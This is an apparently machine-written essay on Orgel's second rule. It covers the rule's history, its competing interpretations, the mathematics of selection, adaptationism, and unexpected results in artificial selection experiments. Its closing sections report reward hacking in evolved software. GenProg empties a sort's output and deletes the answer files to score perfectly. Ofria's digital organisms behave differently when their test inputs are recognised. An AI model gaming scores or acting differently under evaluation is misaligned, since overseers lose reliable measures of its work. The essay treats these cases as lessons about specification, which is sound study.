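# Orgel's second rule: "Evolution is cleverer than you are"

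## Where the rule comes from and what it claims

Orgel's second rule is the biological maxim "Evolution is cleverer than you are." Biologists credit it to Leslie Orgel (1927–2007), a British chemist who began studying the origin of life in mid-career, and they quote it to people who underestimate what natural selection can produce. It is a rule of thumb and partly a joke. People use it to make several quite different claims, some much easier to defend than others.

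Natural selection is the process by which inherited differences that help organisms leave more offspring become more common. Over many generations, small changes of this kind accumulate into eyes and wings. The process has no foresight, so a change can spread by selection only if it helps when it appears, whatever it might make possible later. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1995) gives the example of sexual reproduction. Sex greatly speeds up evolution in the long run, but a sexual parent passes on only half its genes to each offspring, so some more immediate benefit must have kept sex going. One of Darwin's critics complained in 1868 that, on this theory, a maker could produce a flawless machine without knowing how to build one. In *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"*, Dennett accepts this as a fair description of what Darwin discovered.

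"Cleverer" is therefore a figure of speech, and an awkward one. Darwin came to think "natural selection" was a bad term because it made readers imagine somebody selecting. Dennett defends this way of talking because the designs in nature really are brilliant, even though no mind produced them. The rule requires only that the designs be ingenious.

### Orgel and his two rules

Orgel became known as a theoretical chemist who studied metal compounds. One of his papers explains why rubies are red even though chromium oxide, the source of their colour, is green. *Leslie E. Orgel* (Dunitz and Joyce, 2013) is an account of his life by two scientists who worked with him. Jack Dunitz wrote papers with him in the 1950s, and Gerald Joyce was later his graduate student. In April 1953 Orgel drove from Oxford with four colleagues to see the new model of DNA, and first met Francis Crick, who had co-discovered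 its structure. He was elected to the Royal Society at 35. In 1964 he moved to the Salk Institute in California to study how self-copying molecules could first have arisen. Four years later he argued that early life might have relied on RNA, a close chemical relative of DNA, without any proteins, but he then became one of the idea's sharpest critics.

Dunitz and Joyce give two rules. The first begins, "Whenever a spontaneous process is too slow or too inefficient ..." The second, which is much better known, is "Evolution is cleverer than you are." They trace both to experiments in which Orgel and others made molecules evolve in a test tube.

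The biologist Sol Spiegelman had run the first of these experiments in 1967. He put the RNA of a virus that infects bacteria in a tube with the enzyme that copies it and the four chemical building blocks the enzyme needs. The enzyme makes occasional mistakes, and RNA molecules that copy faster leave more copies, so natural selection operates without living cells. In 1969 Spiegelman visited Orgel's laboratory, and together they made the viral RNA evolve resistance to ethidium bromide, a drug that wedges itself between the units of the RNA chain. The starting RNA could not copy at all at a drug concentration of 60 micromolar. The evolved RNA, which they described in 1970, copied readily at 100 micromolar. The aim of the experiment was resistance, but the RNA had also come to depend on the drug and now copied best with it present.

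The other account traces the rule's name to Crick. According to the Salk Institute's *Salk Chemical Evolution Scientist Leslie Orgel Dies* (2007), Crick "once jokingly credited" his friend with the second rule while remarking how often common assumptions rest on a lack of evidence. Dennett, writing while both men were alive, also says Crick named the rule out of mischief, and offers a variant: "Evolution is cleverer than Leslie Orgel!" The two accounts are compatible, since Orgel may well have talked this way about his test tubes and Crick may have turned what he said into a numbered rule.

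Who first put the rule in print is unsettled. The earliest source given in Today in Science History's *Leslie Eleazer Orgel Quotes* is the 2013 memoir, but Dennett's book appeared eighteen years earlier. Reference works cite a still earlier candidate, Starr (1985), *Jean-Henri Fabre and Biological Systematics*, an article on the classification of living things. Crick (1979), in *Split Genes and RNA Splicing*, thanked Orgel for his comments and admitted that biologists, lacking evidence, "had become overconfident in the generality of some of our basic ideas". This is very close to the idea behind the joke in the Salk Institute's account, but the rule does not appear in the article.

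### Three readings

Orgel's second rule is six words long, so listeners have to supply much of its meaning. People use it to make different claims, and the differences become clear when each claim is written out with its premises.

The **impossibility reading** is that "I cannot see how it could evolve" is no evidence that it could not.

1. Failing to think of a route by which a feature evolved counts against the existence of a route only if one would probably have thought of it.
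2. Natural selection has worked on more variants, over more time, than anyone can survey, so people often miss routes that exist.
3. Therefore the failure tells us little or nothing about whether the feature could evolve.

The **hidden-function reading** is that a feature that looks badly designed probably has a reason that nobody has found yet.

1. Selection tends to remove costly arrangements when better variants turn up.
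2. Biologists who judged a feature pointless or clumsy have repeatedly discovered later what it was good for.
3. Therefore the next feature that looks like bad design is probably good design that we do not yet understand.

Dennett reads the rule this way. "Time and again", he writes, biologists puzzled by some "apparently futile or maladroit bit of bad design" have come to see that they had underestimated it. The second premise is a claim about a track record, and in this passage Dennett doesn't count the cases where the design really was bad. Whether the record supports him is part of the long dispute over adaptationism, the practice of explaining an organism's features, by default, as products of selection for a function. Crick and Orgel, the two men behind the rule, did not always follow this practice themselves. Crick allowed that a fair proportion of the extra stretches of DNA inside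 genes might do nothing, and he credited Orgel with the point that DNA can spread within a genome just by being good at getting copied. The next year they published a joint paper on such "selfish DNA".

The **outwitting reading** is that people who set up a selection process should expect results they did not foresee.

1. Selection keeps whatever does best under the conditions that actually hold, by whatever route.
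2. The people who set those conditions can foresee only some of the routes, and the conditions rarely match exactly what they want.
3. Therefore they should expect to be surprised, sometimes unpleasantly.

Dunitz and Joyce apply the rule to laboratory experiments. When an experiment in directed evolution goes wrong, the usual explanation is "You get what you select for". They call this a corollary of the second rule, because anyone as clever as evolution would always know how to select for what they wanted. Programmers who evolve software have had the same problem. On the outwitting reading, the results need not be well designed. A crude trick that ruins the experiment confirms this reading as well as an elegant enzyme does, so someone can accept it and still think the hidden-function reading is mostly false.

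### Does the impossibility reading hold up?

The Salk Institute describes the rule as a general reply to "arguments made from ignorance", which treat the lack of a known explanation as proof that none exists. The rule is a good reply to such arguments. Dennett recounts more than a century of attempts to prove that natural selection could not have been enough by itself. The sceptics found real puzzles, and then somebody, often one of the sceptics, found the mechanism that solved them.

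His best example shows how an apparent proof that something cannot evolve can fail because its author left out something ordinary, in this case learning. Suppose that the members of a species differ at birth in how their brains are wired, that exactly one wiring gives a large advantage, and that every other wiring, however close to it, gives none. Without learning, it seems that the good wiring cannot become common. Near misses do no better than distant ones, and the rare animal with the right genes will almost always mate with one that lacks them, so their offspring will usually lose the combination. But suppose the animals can also change their wiring at random during their lives, and keep the good wiring if they find it. An animal born a few steps away will probably find it, and an animal born far away probably will not. Being born close is now an advantage, so genes that put an animal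 there will spread, and selection can move the population gradually towards the good wiring. The psychologist James Mark Baldwin described this effect in 1896. Biologists have argued ever since about how much it matters in nature, so the example does not show that any particular behaviour evolved this way.

Molecular biology has a case with more evidence behind it. Until the late 1970s biologists assumed that a gene was one continuous stretch of DNA. Then they found that animal genes are often split into pieces, separated by long stretches that aren't used to make the protein. The cell copies the whole length into RNA, cuts out these interruptions and joins up the rest. The chicken gene for the egg-white protein ovalbumin has at least seven interruptions, which together are three times as long as the rest of the gene. Crick admitted that in September 1976 he had no idea that a typical gene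 might be split, and doubted that anybody else had. By 1979 it was clear that split genes existed. Crick could list three ways in which a new interruption might arise but couldn't say which was right, so not knowing how split genes arose had been no guide to whether they existed.

Let R be the hypothesis that a route exists, and E the finding that competent people have looked for one and found none. Assume that nobody ever finds a route that is not there. Then learning E multiplies the odds against R by 1/P(E | R), where P(E | R) is the chance that the searchers would miss a real route. If that chance is 90%, the odds against R rise by a factor of about 1.1, which should hardly change anyone's mind. If it is 10%, they rise by a factor of ten. Calling a failed search "no evidence" against a route is therefore a slight exaggeration, and the rule weakens as biologists come to understand the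 system better.

Even in its strongest form, the rule only removes an objection. Showing that a feature could have evolved, for all we know, doesn't show that it did, or how. Crick argued in an interview for the archive Web of Stories that it is not enough to see no reason in principle why natural selection could not have done something. The more cases biologists have worked out in detail, the better they can answer someone who insists that "it couldn't have happened that way because ..."

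That "because" matters, since some objections come from a lack of imagination and others from knowledge of how selection works, and the rule by itself does not answer the second kind. Split genes again illustrate this. One attractive idea in 1979 was that the interruptions let evolution shuffle the useful pieces into new proteins. Crick thought that such shuffling very likely happened, but he warned against "the fallacy of evolutionary foresight", which here would mean explaining why an interruption persists by a benefit that comes only long afterwards. If the benefit comes too late, the useless stretch will have disappeared first. Orgel's rule does not answer this objection, because Crick based it on how selection works and not on a failure to imagine something.

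A 2024 post on the economics site Econlib cites Orgel's rule but ignores the difference when discussing the kakapo, a flightless New Zealand parrot. The male attracts mates with a deep boom that is hard to locate, and the birds breed only when a certain tree is in fruit. The post explains this apparent incompetence as an efficient adaptation: with no predators, slow breeding kept the kakapo from overrunning its island. In the comments, the writer Gwern pointed out that selection does not work that way. A kakapo that bred faster than its neighbours would leave more descendants, and its genes would spread, whatever happened to the population as a whole. He suggested instead that the males are competing in display while the females compare them and reject most of them, which requires no bird to hold back for the good of the species.

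Replying that evolution is cleverer than Gwern would not support the post, because the same reply could defend any claim about any animal, including the claim that kakapos breed slowly for the good of the trees. Arguments from mechanism do sometimes fail, but the one about brain wiring failed because its author had missed a particular step. The rule is a reason to keep looking for such a step, not a substitute for finding one.

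### Markets and institutions

The Econlib post uses parrots to argue that customs which seem senseless may be useful, and that reformers should set a high bar before overriding them. Its author grants, following the economist Friedrich Hayek, that inherited rules sometimes fail to adapt when the world changes. On the blog Cafe Hayek, DBx (2026) quotes Dennett's passage and applies it "with no less force" to markets. He argues that nobody knows enough to recount how a single supermarket keeps its shelves full, so economists who cannot see the point of a market practice should not conclude that it is harmful. Commenters on the forum LessWrong have extended the rule to institutions in general, though others there object that evolution is plainly stupid.

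These are mostly hidden-function arguments, so they depend on that reading's first premise. Their proponents have to show that selection has acted on the custom or business practice in question, and that it removed the versions that worked badly for the people now asked to leave it alone. DBx points to the trial and error of the market as a possible selection process. For customs, the Econlib post offers the example of the kakapo, a flightless parrot.

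## How good a designer natural selection is

Natural selection can produce clever designs without being a clever process. A hawk's eye shows that selection can reach an excellent design, but not how many failures came first or how many better designs selection missed. The hidden-function reading of Orgel's rule depends on how often selection misses better designs. If it usually finds the best arrangement, a feature that looks like a blunder probably isn't one, but if it finds only designs a small step from the existing one, real blunders should be common.

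### A procedure without understanding

Dennett describes natural selection as an algorithm, a procedure whose steps require no understanding and which dependably gives its result whatever material it runs on. He illustrates this with a knockout tournament in coin-tossing. If 1,024 people enter, one of them will have won ten tosses in a row after ten rounds. The organiser can promise this beforehand, though nobody has any skill. Natural selection, unlike coin-tossing, also involves inheritance. A fast antelope's children tend to be fast, so each round begins where the last one ended, whereas a champion coin-tosser's children are no better at it than anyone else's. Selection tends to spread whatever reproduces best, and Dennett adds that it is not a procedure for making antelopes or people. A few early accidents could have led to quite different animals.

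The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, best known for his warnings about artificial intelligence, agrees that natural selection is mindless and describes it much more harshly. In *The Wonder of Evolution*, Yudkowsky (2007) says the marvel is that it works at all. If a clever designer made living things, someone has to explain where the designer came from, and that explanation can only end with something that needed no designer. A stupid process that works meets that requirement. He thinks the first molecule to copy itself was an accident and copied itself very badly, and that anyone who credits it with more has missed the point.

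Natural selection can produce designs that work against each other. Foxes look designed to catch rabbits, which look designed to escape them. Yudkowsky (2007) remarks in *An Alien God* that nobody designs a toaster with one part to bring electricity to the coils and another to keep it away. He therefore writes of "evolutions" in the plural, one for each breeding population. His essays on evolution don't mention Orgel, but they are a good test of the rule because he calculates how slow selection is.

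### How slowly a good mutation spreads

Suppose that animals with a new mutation leave on average 1 + s times as many offspring as animals without it, in a population of N. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, gives two standard formulas:

- Chance that the mutation spreads to the whole population ≈ 2s
- Generations this takes, if it happens ≈ 2 ln(N) / s

A mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading through a population of 100,000, and needs about 768 generations to do so. At 25 years per human generation, that is about 19,000 years.

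The chance is so low because a new mutation starts in a single animal, which may leave no offspring that carry it. Suppose the number of copies each copy leaves follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 1 + s, and let p be the chance that the mutation's line never dies out. The line dies out only if the lines of all those copies do, so 1 − p = e^(−(1 + s)p). For small s, p is close to 2s. When s is 0.03, p is 5.8%, so a mutation whose effect Yudkowsky calls "pretty darned large" still disappears about 94 times out of 100.

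The formula for time comes from the ratio of carriers to non-carriers, which grows by a factor of 1 + s each generation. The ratio has to rise from about 1/N to about N, a factor of N², which takes ln(N²)/s, or 2 ln(N)/s, generations. Population size makes little difference. In a population of 500,000, the same mutation takes 875 generations, only 107 more. The size of the advantage matters far more. A mutation with a 1% advantage in a population of a million takes 2,763 generations.

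A mutation that disappears can arise again, but not soon. If a given base of DNA is miscopied once in a hundred million copies, a particular error will recur about once every hundred generations in a population of a million. With a 6% chance of taking hold each time, the mutation has to arise about 17 times on average before it does, which takes roughly 1,700 generations.

These averages assume a well-mixed population of constant size and a small, steady advantage that is present in animals with only one copy of the mutation. The first formula fails when the advantage is large, giving an impossible 150% if s is 0.75. A mutation is more likely to spread if the population is growing and less likely if it is shrinking.

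A mutation with a 0.1% advantage would take about 9,200 generations to go from 0.01% of a population to half of it if it helps in a single copy, but about ten million if it is recessive, meaning that it has an effect only in animals with two copies. When a recessive mutation is that rare, only one animal in a hundred million has two copies, so selection barely affects its spread. *The Wisdom of Nature* (2008), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the researcher Anders Sandberg, gives the 9,200 figure but describes the mutation as recessive.

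### Parts that need each other

Evolution is even slower when mutations are useful only in combination. Suppose that mutation B gives a 5% advantage to animals that also have mutation A, and no advantage to any others. While 1% of the population has A, the average advantage of B is 0.05%, and its chance of spreading is 0.1%. Once every animal has A, the chance is 10%. Yudkowsky accepts that selection for B is already significant when half the population has A, so the spread of the two can overlap somewhat. But for the most part, B can spread only after A has, and an improved version of A that depends on B can spread only after B has. Each step takes about a thousand generations, so a complicated organ takes millions of years to evolve.

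A programmer can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. She can make one part for the sake of another that she'll add later, change several parts together, and learn from a single failed test which parts to check. She can also copy what other programmers have done. Species rarely can. If snakes evolve a better venom, foxes don't get it, although viruses do occasionally carry genes from one species to another. Yudkowsky points out that biologists knew of only three freely rotating wheels in nature, including the tail of some bacteria and the enzyme that makes most of a cell's fuel.

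Selection can also get stuck with a flawed design. In the human eye, the nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a gap in the retina, which causes a blind spot. Some other animals have evolved retinas with the fibres behind these cells. Turning ours around would require matching changes to the cells and the wiring. A mutation that made only one of these changes would leave the animal blind, so selection would act against it even if it could lead to better eyes in later generations.

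Selection can still build machinery in which every part is necessary. It can add part B when part A is already there, then alter A so that it needs B. After enough rounds of this, removing any part breaks the whole. *The Wonder of Evolution* gives the example of DNA, which stores the instructions for proteins, and the ribosome, which reads them. Neither seems useful without the other. But RNA can both store information and drive chemical reactions, though it does each rather poorly, so it could have come first and done both jobs until other molecules took them over. Yudkowsky thinks this almost certainly happened, though Orgel came to be much less sure.

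### What scale and time make up for

Selection can succeed despite being this slow partly because a population tries out a huge number of mutations at once, while the formulas follow only one. At Yudkowsky's error rate, a genome of three billion bases, about the length of ours, picks up some 30 errors each time a cell copies it for the next generation. A million births therefore produce at least 30 million new mutations. Nearly all are useless or harmful, but several good ones can spread at the same time, and sex can combine mutations from different animals in a single descendant.

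Selection also tests its variants in the real world, whereas an engineer works from a theory of how things behave and may never try a good design that the theory rules out. A commenter on *The Wonder of Evolution* stressed this difference. The reply was that evolution is stupid precisely because it has no theory, since it adapts animals to conditions that may be about to change. Both are right, and the first point explains why selection can find designs nobody would have thought of. Another of Yudkowsky's readers quoted the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who argue that because mutations are random, evolution can reach "subtle solutions that only a superhuman, omniscient engineer could have intentionally designed".

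Natural selection has also had more than three billion years to work, while engineers have had a few centuries of modern science. Yudkowsky granted in 2007 that nobody could build a self-replicating machine the size of a butterfly. Cameras beat the eye at many things, including looking straight at the sun, but no camera grows from a single cell and repairs itself using nutrients from grass. Orgel's rule is a fair description of the butterfly, but it is badly misleading about how butterflies came about, because that way of working would be unacceptable in almost any engineer.

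### Does bad design usually have a hidden reason?

Natural selection takes only small steps and cannot plan a way out of a dead end, so it ought to leave some mistakes behind. How many it leaves is a large part of the dispute over adaptationism, which the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin made one of the best known in biology. Their example was St Mark's Basilica in Venice, where a dome rests on rounded arches. A dome built this way leaves tapering triangular spaces between the arches, which they called spandrels, whether anyone wants them or not. Mosaics fill these spaces so beautifully that a visitor might suppose the architect designed the spaces for them. Gould and Lewontin (1979) argued in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* that many features of organisms are by-products, as these spaces are.

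In "The Spandrels of San Marco", Gould and Lewontin complained that adaptationists break an organism into separate traits and invent a story about how each is useful. If one story fails, they look for another, and if a trait is plainly imperfect, they call it a compromise between competing demands, which makes the imperfection an adaptation too. *Tyrannosaurus* no doubt used its tiny front legs for something, but it doesn't follow that they shrank for that purpose. They may have shrunk as a side effect of changes in growth that enlarged the head and hind legs. Gould later insisted, in *The Pattern of Life's History*, that the paper was aimed at the belief that selection explains everything about the form of organisms, and was no attempt "to trash Darwinian natural selection".

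Dennett replied at length in the same book that popularised Orgel's rule. He argued that the Venetian example backfires because the triangles, properly called pendentives, may well have had a purpose. Builders knew other ways to fill the corners under a dome, and this one provides a smooth surface that is very good for mosaics. His more important argument is that biologists have to ask "What is this for?", like an engineer taking apart a rival's machine. Even to show that a feature is a by-product or the result of some constraint, they have to ask what a well-designed organism would have had in its place.

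This is a good defence of asking the question. But the hidden-function reading also assumes that the answer will usually be a function, and this defence gives no reason to expect that.

Orgel and Crick supplied one of the best cases against the rule. Biologists had long wondered why some salamanders have many times more DNA than people do. In *Selfish DNA*, Orgel and Crick (1980) suggested that much of the excess spreads within the genome without doing anything for the animal, and they compared it to a parasite that isn't too harmful. Selection still acts on this DNA, but it favours sequences that copy themselves, so there may be no benefit to the salamander to find. They allowed that organisms would occasionally use such DNA.

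Some features can spread without selection. In a population of N animals, each with two copies of every gene, a new mutation with no effect has a 1/(2N) chance of eventually spreading to all of them by luck. For 10,000 animals, that is one in 20,000. In a population this size, luck outweighs an advantage as small as 0.001%, so the 2s formula fails. It would give a mutation with that advantage a one in 50,000 chance of spreading, which is lower than the chance for a mutation with no effect. Luck outweighs equally small disadvantages too, so slightly harmful features can spread through a small population.

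Koonin (2016), in *Splendor and misery of adaptation, or the importance of neutral null for understanding evolution*, concludes that biologists should start from neutral evolution, meaning change by chance among variants that selection doesn't effectively tell apart. On this view, they should assume that a stretch of DNA is there because it did too little harm for selection to remove it, unless they have evidence that it does something useful. Such evidence might be that the stretch has stayed the same for many millions of years while its neighbours changed. Koonin's case is strongest for genomes. Chance is much easier to rule out as the explanation of an eye, which has many parts that work together and uses considerable resources. A hidden function is therefore a reasonable first guess for a puzzling feature of such an organ, but not for an arbitrary stretch of DNA.

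The appendix has a modest role in the immune system, so people who called it useless were wrong. But it can also become infected, often in young people, and without surgery the infection can kill. Bostrom and Sandberg think our ancestors would probably have been better off without one. However, a smaller appendix seems to become infected more easily, so natural selection may be unable to remove it gradually. A biologist who found the immune function and looked no further would misunderstand why we have an appendix.

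### Why have we not already evolved to be that way?

Bostrom and Sandberg turned the sensible part of the hidden-function reading into a question about proposed human enhancements, such as drugs or genetic changes that would improve a healthy person's memory. The question, which they call the "evolutionary optimality challenge", is why we have not already evolved to be that way if it would be an improvement. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Algernon's Law*, had made a similar point more bluntly, that any simple, major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage. Bostrom and Sandberg's question leaves more room for exceptions, and they describe three kinds of good answer.

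The tradeoffs behind a feature can change when conditions are no longer those in which it evolved. Storing plenty of fat helped people survive when food was scarce, but it is a health risk where food is always available.

Value discordance arises because natural selection favors leaving the most surviving descendants, and people want something else. Contraception is an obvious example, since people want a way to turn fertility off and selection, unsurprisingly, did not provide one.

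Evolutionary restrictions are cases where selection could not produce an improvement, got stuck before reaching it, or hasn't had time to reach it. For example, no animal has a titanium skeleton, even though one might be useful.

If none of these answers fits, the proposal probably has a hidden drawback. A drug that lets people sleep less may interfere with functions of sleep that scientists understand poorly, even though it might seem to meet the challenge because sleep saves energy and food is now plentiful. In *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, an updated version of the argument, Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) advise caution in such cases. Even a good answer doesn't prove that an enhancement is safe, so clinical trials are still necessary.

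For sickle-cell disease, we can calculate how well natural selection does. One copy of the sickle-cell gene variant protects against malaria, while two copies cause a serious blood disease. Suppose, for illustration, that where malaria is common, people with one copy have a fitness of 1, people with none have 0.9, and people with two have 0.1. Selection changes the frequency of the variant until it does as well, on average, as the ordinary version, which happens at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9), or 10%. If people mate at random, 81% of children then have no copy, 18% have one and 1% have two. The average fitness is 0.91, compared with 0.90 if the variant had never existed and 1 if everyone had a single copy.

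Selection therefore stops at a tenth of the possible gain. It can't give everyone one copy, because two parents with one copy each have a 25% chance of having a child with two copies and a 25% chance of having a child with none. Parents who used genetic screening to have a child with exactly one copy would do better than selection can, because of the test rather than any greater cleverness.

Bostrom and colleagues mention another variant, HbC, that protects people who have two copies without giving them sickle-cell disease. A population in which everyone had two copies would seem to have solved the problem, but by their account HbC stays rare because it is a disadvantage when paired with either of the more common versions, as a new variant nearly always is.

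## What happens when people choose what to select for

In a laboratory, people can choose which animals leave the most offspring, which nobody does in nature. If Orgel's rule means that evolution outwits people, the results should surprise whoever makes the choice. Biologists have tried this kind of selection with living animals, and programmers have tried it with software.

### Wade's beetles

One of the best-known experiments grew out of a dispute about whether predators restrain their breeding to avoid exhausting their prey. Before 1966 several serious biologists, including Vero Wynne-Edwards, believed that they do. This is the kakapo argument again, and it has the same weakness, because foxes that don't hold back will leave more cubs. The biologists replied that greedier groups of foxes would starve, while restrained groups would survive and colonize the empty territory.

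In *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, Yudkowsky accepts that restraint could evolve, but only if C/B < F, where C is the fitness a fox loses by restraining itself, B is the fitness its neighbours gain, and F is the average relatedness between them. In one simulation he cites, restrained and selfish animals coexist when restraint reduces an animal's fitness by 3%, wholly restrained groups do twice as well as wholly selfish ones, and each group has 25 members. If the groups have 50 members, or if restraint reduces fitness by 6%, the selfish animals take over completely.

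In the 1970s the biologist Michael Wade imposed group selection on flour beetles by keeping them in separate populations and controlling which populations could reproduce. In one treatment he favoured the populations with the fewest adults, in another those with the most, and he compared both with controls. The populations changed substantially within a few generations, according to Indiana University's *IU biologist's landmark research expands understanding of evolution and natural selection* (2026). Yudkowsky writes that in the populations selected for low numbers, "the adults adapted to cannibalize eggs and larvae, especially female larvae", rather than restrain their breeding. He calls this result "massively obvious in retrospect".

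The actual results were more complicated. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reports in *Deep atheism and AI risk* that he checked Wade's paper and found that the beetles selected for small populations ate fewer eggs and larvae on average than the controls did. He found nothing in it about female larvae. But the average is misleading, because different populations had become small in different ways. They differed significantly from one another in five of the nine traits Wade measured. Some had more cannibalism than the controls, while in others the beetles took longer to develop or laid fewer eggs.

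Laying fewer eggs is close to what Wynne-Edwards had in mind, so Yudkowsky's moral is too neat. The result still supports the outwitting reading rather well. Wade selected for a low number of adults, and a population can reach a low number by any of these routes. *Priority determines Tribolium competitive outcome in a food-limited environment* mentions that adult flour beetles eat eggs anyway, so more cannibalism required no new behaviour. Biologists would have missed the cannibalism if they had predicted only restraint, and the slower development even if they had found cannibalism obvious.

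Selecting among groups can also have no effect. *Experimental evolution in Heterandria formosa, a livebearing fish* describes six rounds of selection for larger or smaller populations, after which neither had evolved. Large populations did not reliably give rise to large ones, so selection had little heritable variation to act on. Wade and his co-authors have since collected 280 studies of selection acting at more than one level, but Indiana University reports that they concede some studies that found no effect probably went unpublished.

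William Muir, an animal breeder at Purdue University, wanted to get more eggs from caged hens. ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* describes two ways of choosing the parents. Breeding from the best layer in each cage reduced egg production, and after six generations the birds were attacking one another incessantly. A hen can be the best layer in her cage by laying more eggs or by attacking the others until they lay fewer, so Muir, like the test-tube experimenters, got what he selected for. Breeding from every hen in the best cages raised production by 160% in six generations. According to Indiana University, deaths from pecking fell from 68% to under 9%.

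### The order in which people think of answers

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, explains why Wynne-Edwards and his colleagues thought of restraint but not cannibalism. He imagines a tribe that expects food to run short. Somebody may suggest that each couple have only one child. Nobody will suggest that everyone have as many children as possible and then eat one another's daughters, because that plan never comes to mind. People think efficiently partly because they go straight to the sort of plan they would like, without first listing the awful ones.

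But how a plan ranks depends on the selection process. Under natural selection, genes for unlimited breeding and cannibalism would quickly replace genes for restraint. Yudkowsky adds that the two seem about equally simple as mutations, so there is no reason to expect restraint to appear first.

Yudkowsky doubts that pointing this out does much good. A biologist who hears that evolution doesn't think like him rarely drops his conclusion and starts again. Instead, he looks for a reason why natural selection would favor the plan he already liked. Yudkowsky thinks the story about colonists was such a reason.

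Some of Yudkowsky's readers objected that people do think of ugly plans. One said that people think of them all the time and discard them without comment. Another pointed out that societies short of resources have traditionally enslaved their neighbours. Yudkowsky replied that he had claimed only that cannibalising girls had not occurred to these biologists, not that no human would think of it. This narrower claim suggests that an experimenter can take the precaution of listing, before starting, the ways of meeting the target that he would hate. The list won't be complete. Slow development, for example, would have been easy to leave out because it is not especially horrible.

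### Surprises in evolving software

In digital evolution, a computer copies candidate designs with random changes, scores each one with a fitness function, and makes more copies of those that score well. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, asked researchers for stories about results that had surprised them. They received 90 submissions, chose 32 stories and sorted them into four categories:

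- Misspecified fitness functions: the score rewards something other than what the researcher wanted.
- Unintended debugging: the candidates exploit a fault in the software or hardware that nobody knew about.
- Exceeded expectations: the result is a legitimate solution that the researcher had not considered or had thought impossible.
- Convergence with biology: the result resembles something in nature, although nobody built the resemblance in.

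One example in the biological category shows that a feature can look useful without having a hidden function. Peter Krcah, a researcher in Prague, evolved swimming creatures made of simulated blocks. One had a small fin on its back, placed so carefully that it looked useful. The fin had no function and was the remains of a large random block from early in the creature's ancestry. The program had no mutation that could remove a block, so selection had shrunk this one to the smallest size allowed and moved it to where it did least harm.

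Krcah also tried to evolve creatures that jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached during the test. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground. Occasionally it also produced tall towers that never moved but scored well because their centre of gravity was already high.

For his next experiments, Krcah scored each creature by the greatest height reached by the block that started closest to the ground, so a motionless tower scored nothing. Some of the new creatures were extremely tall and scored nearly ten times better than the earlier ones. The scores suggested that the fix had worked, but when Krcah watched the creatures move, he saw that it hadn't. A typical one had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole, and its foot was the block being measured. It kicked the foot off the ground, fell head first and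 somersaulted, swinging the foot high into the air as the head came down.

A creature has to push harder to jump higher, but the height of its swinging foot depends largely on the length of the pole, which a random mutation can increase much more easily than it can improve a jump. Krcah could have scored how far the centre of gravity rose above its starting height, which would have ruled out both tricks. But a tall creature could then have scored well by starting in a crouch and standing up.

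### Three causes of surprise

These stories have three main causes: a wrong score, a faulty simulator, and a good idea that nobody had thought of. A researcher should change the score in the first case, fix the simulator in the second, and keep the result in the third. All three can first appear as a score that seems too good to be true.

Wrong scores are the most familiar cause, and AI researchers call the result reward hacking. GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it, scored candidates by how many tests they passed. Researchers gave it a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which passed because it had no numbers out of order. In another experiment, a candidate deleted the files that held the correct answers, after which every candidate received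 a perfect score.

A test can also give misleading scores if it is too predictable. Kai Olav Ellefsen and two colleagues wanted simulated agents to learn during their lives which objects were food and which were poison, so they changed which were which every generation. Some evolved networks did very well while ignoring most of what they could sense. The experimenters had always alternated food and poison, so an agent could succeed by eating every other object. Putting the objects in random order solved the problem.

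Charles Ofria had more trouble preventing digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant separately, always with the same inputs, and removed any that copied faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, and kept getting faster outside the test. When Ofria varied the inputs, organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up copying. One that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. He finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

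A sensible score can still reward bad solutions if the simulator is faulty. In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software to control the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected this to take many generations, but solutions with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once. They produced forces too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero, which the simulator treated as a very gentle landing.

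Lehman and colleagues don't always distinguish misspecified fitness functions from flawed models in the same way. They classify a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon, which placed every atom at the same point in space, as a case of a misspecified fitness function. But the physicists did want low energy, and the fault lay in their model, which allowed atoms to overlap. The physicists corrected the model, got a result that broke another law of physics, and ended the collaboration.

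Sometimes a search finds an unexpected solution without exploiting a fault in the setup. Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking when damaged. They searched for the fastest way to walk for every combination of the share of time each foot spent on the ground. One combination kept all six feet off the ground the whole time, which the team thought was impossible, but the search found that the robot could flip onto its back and walk on its elbows.

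Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici's robots give a clue to why blind search finds such things. The robots had two wheels and had to drive towards a light. In the well-known design, the robot makes small corrections to the left and right, but many of the evolved robots spun their way to the light. The well-known design needs a delicate balance between its connections, so very few settings produce it, while a great many produce spinning. Blind search is likely to come across common designs like spinning first, whereas people start with designs that seem sensible to them. Spinning still worked at high speeds and was less likely to leave a robot stuck in a corner, although it looks wasteful.

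Adrian Thompson used a chip whose connections can be rearranged by software to evolve a circuit that could tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one. After 5,000 generations, he had a circuit that did this perfectly. Lehman and colleagues report that it worked less well when he disabled the parts that were not connected to the main circuit. Those parts seem to have influenced the rest through subtle electromagnetic effects, which a human designer would not have considered using. But the circuit also depended on the quirks of that particular chip and on the temperature of the laboratory. Thompson had tested his candidates only under those conditions, so his score did not favor circuits that would work elsewhere.

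### How much the anecdotes prove

Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprise is common in digital evolution, but their collection can't show how common. They asked for surprising stories and published the best ones, and nobody counted the experiments that went as planned. The ninety submissions could have come from 200 experiments or 200,000. They propose a survey to measure how often surprises happen.

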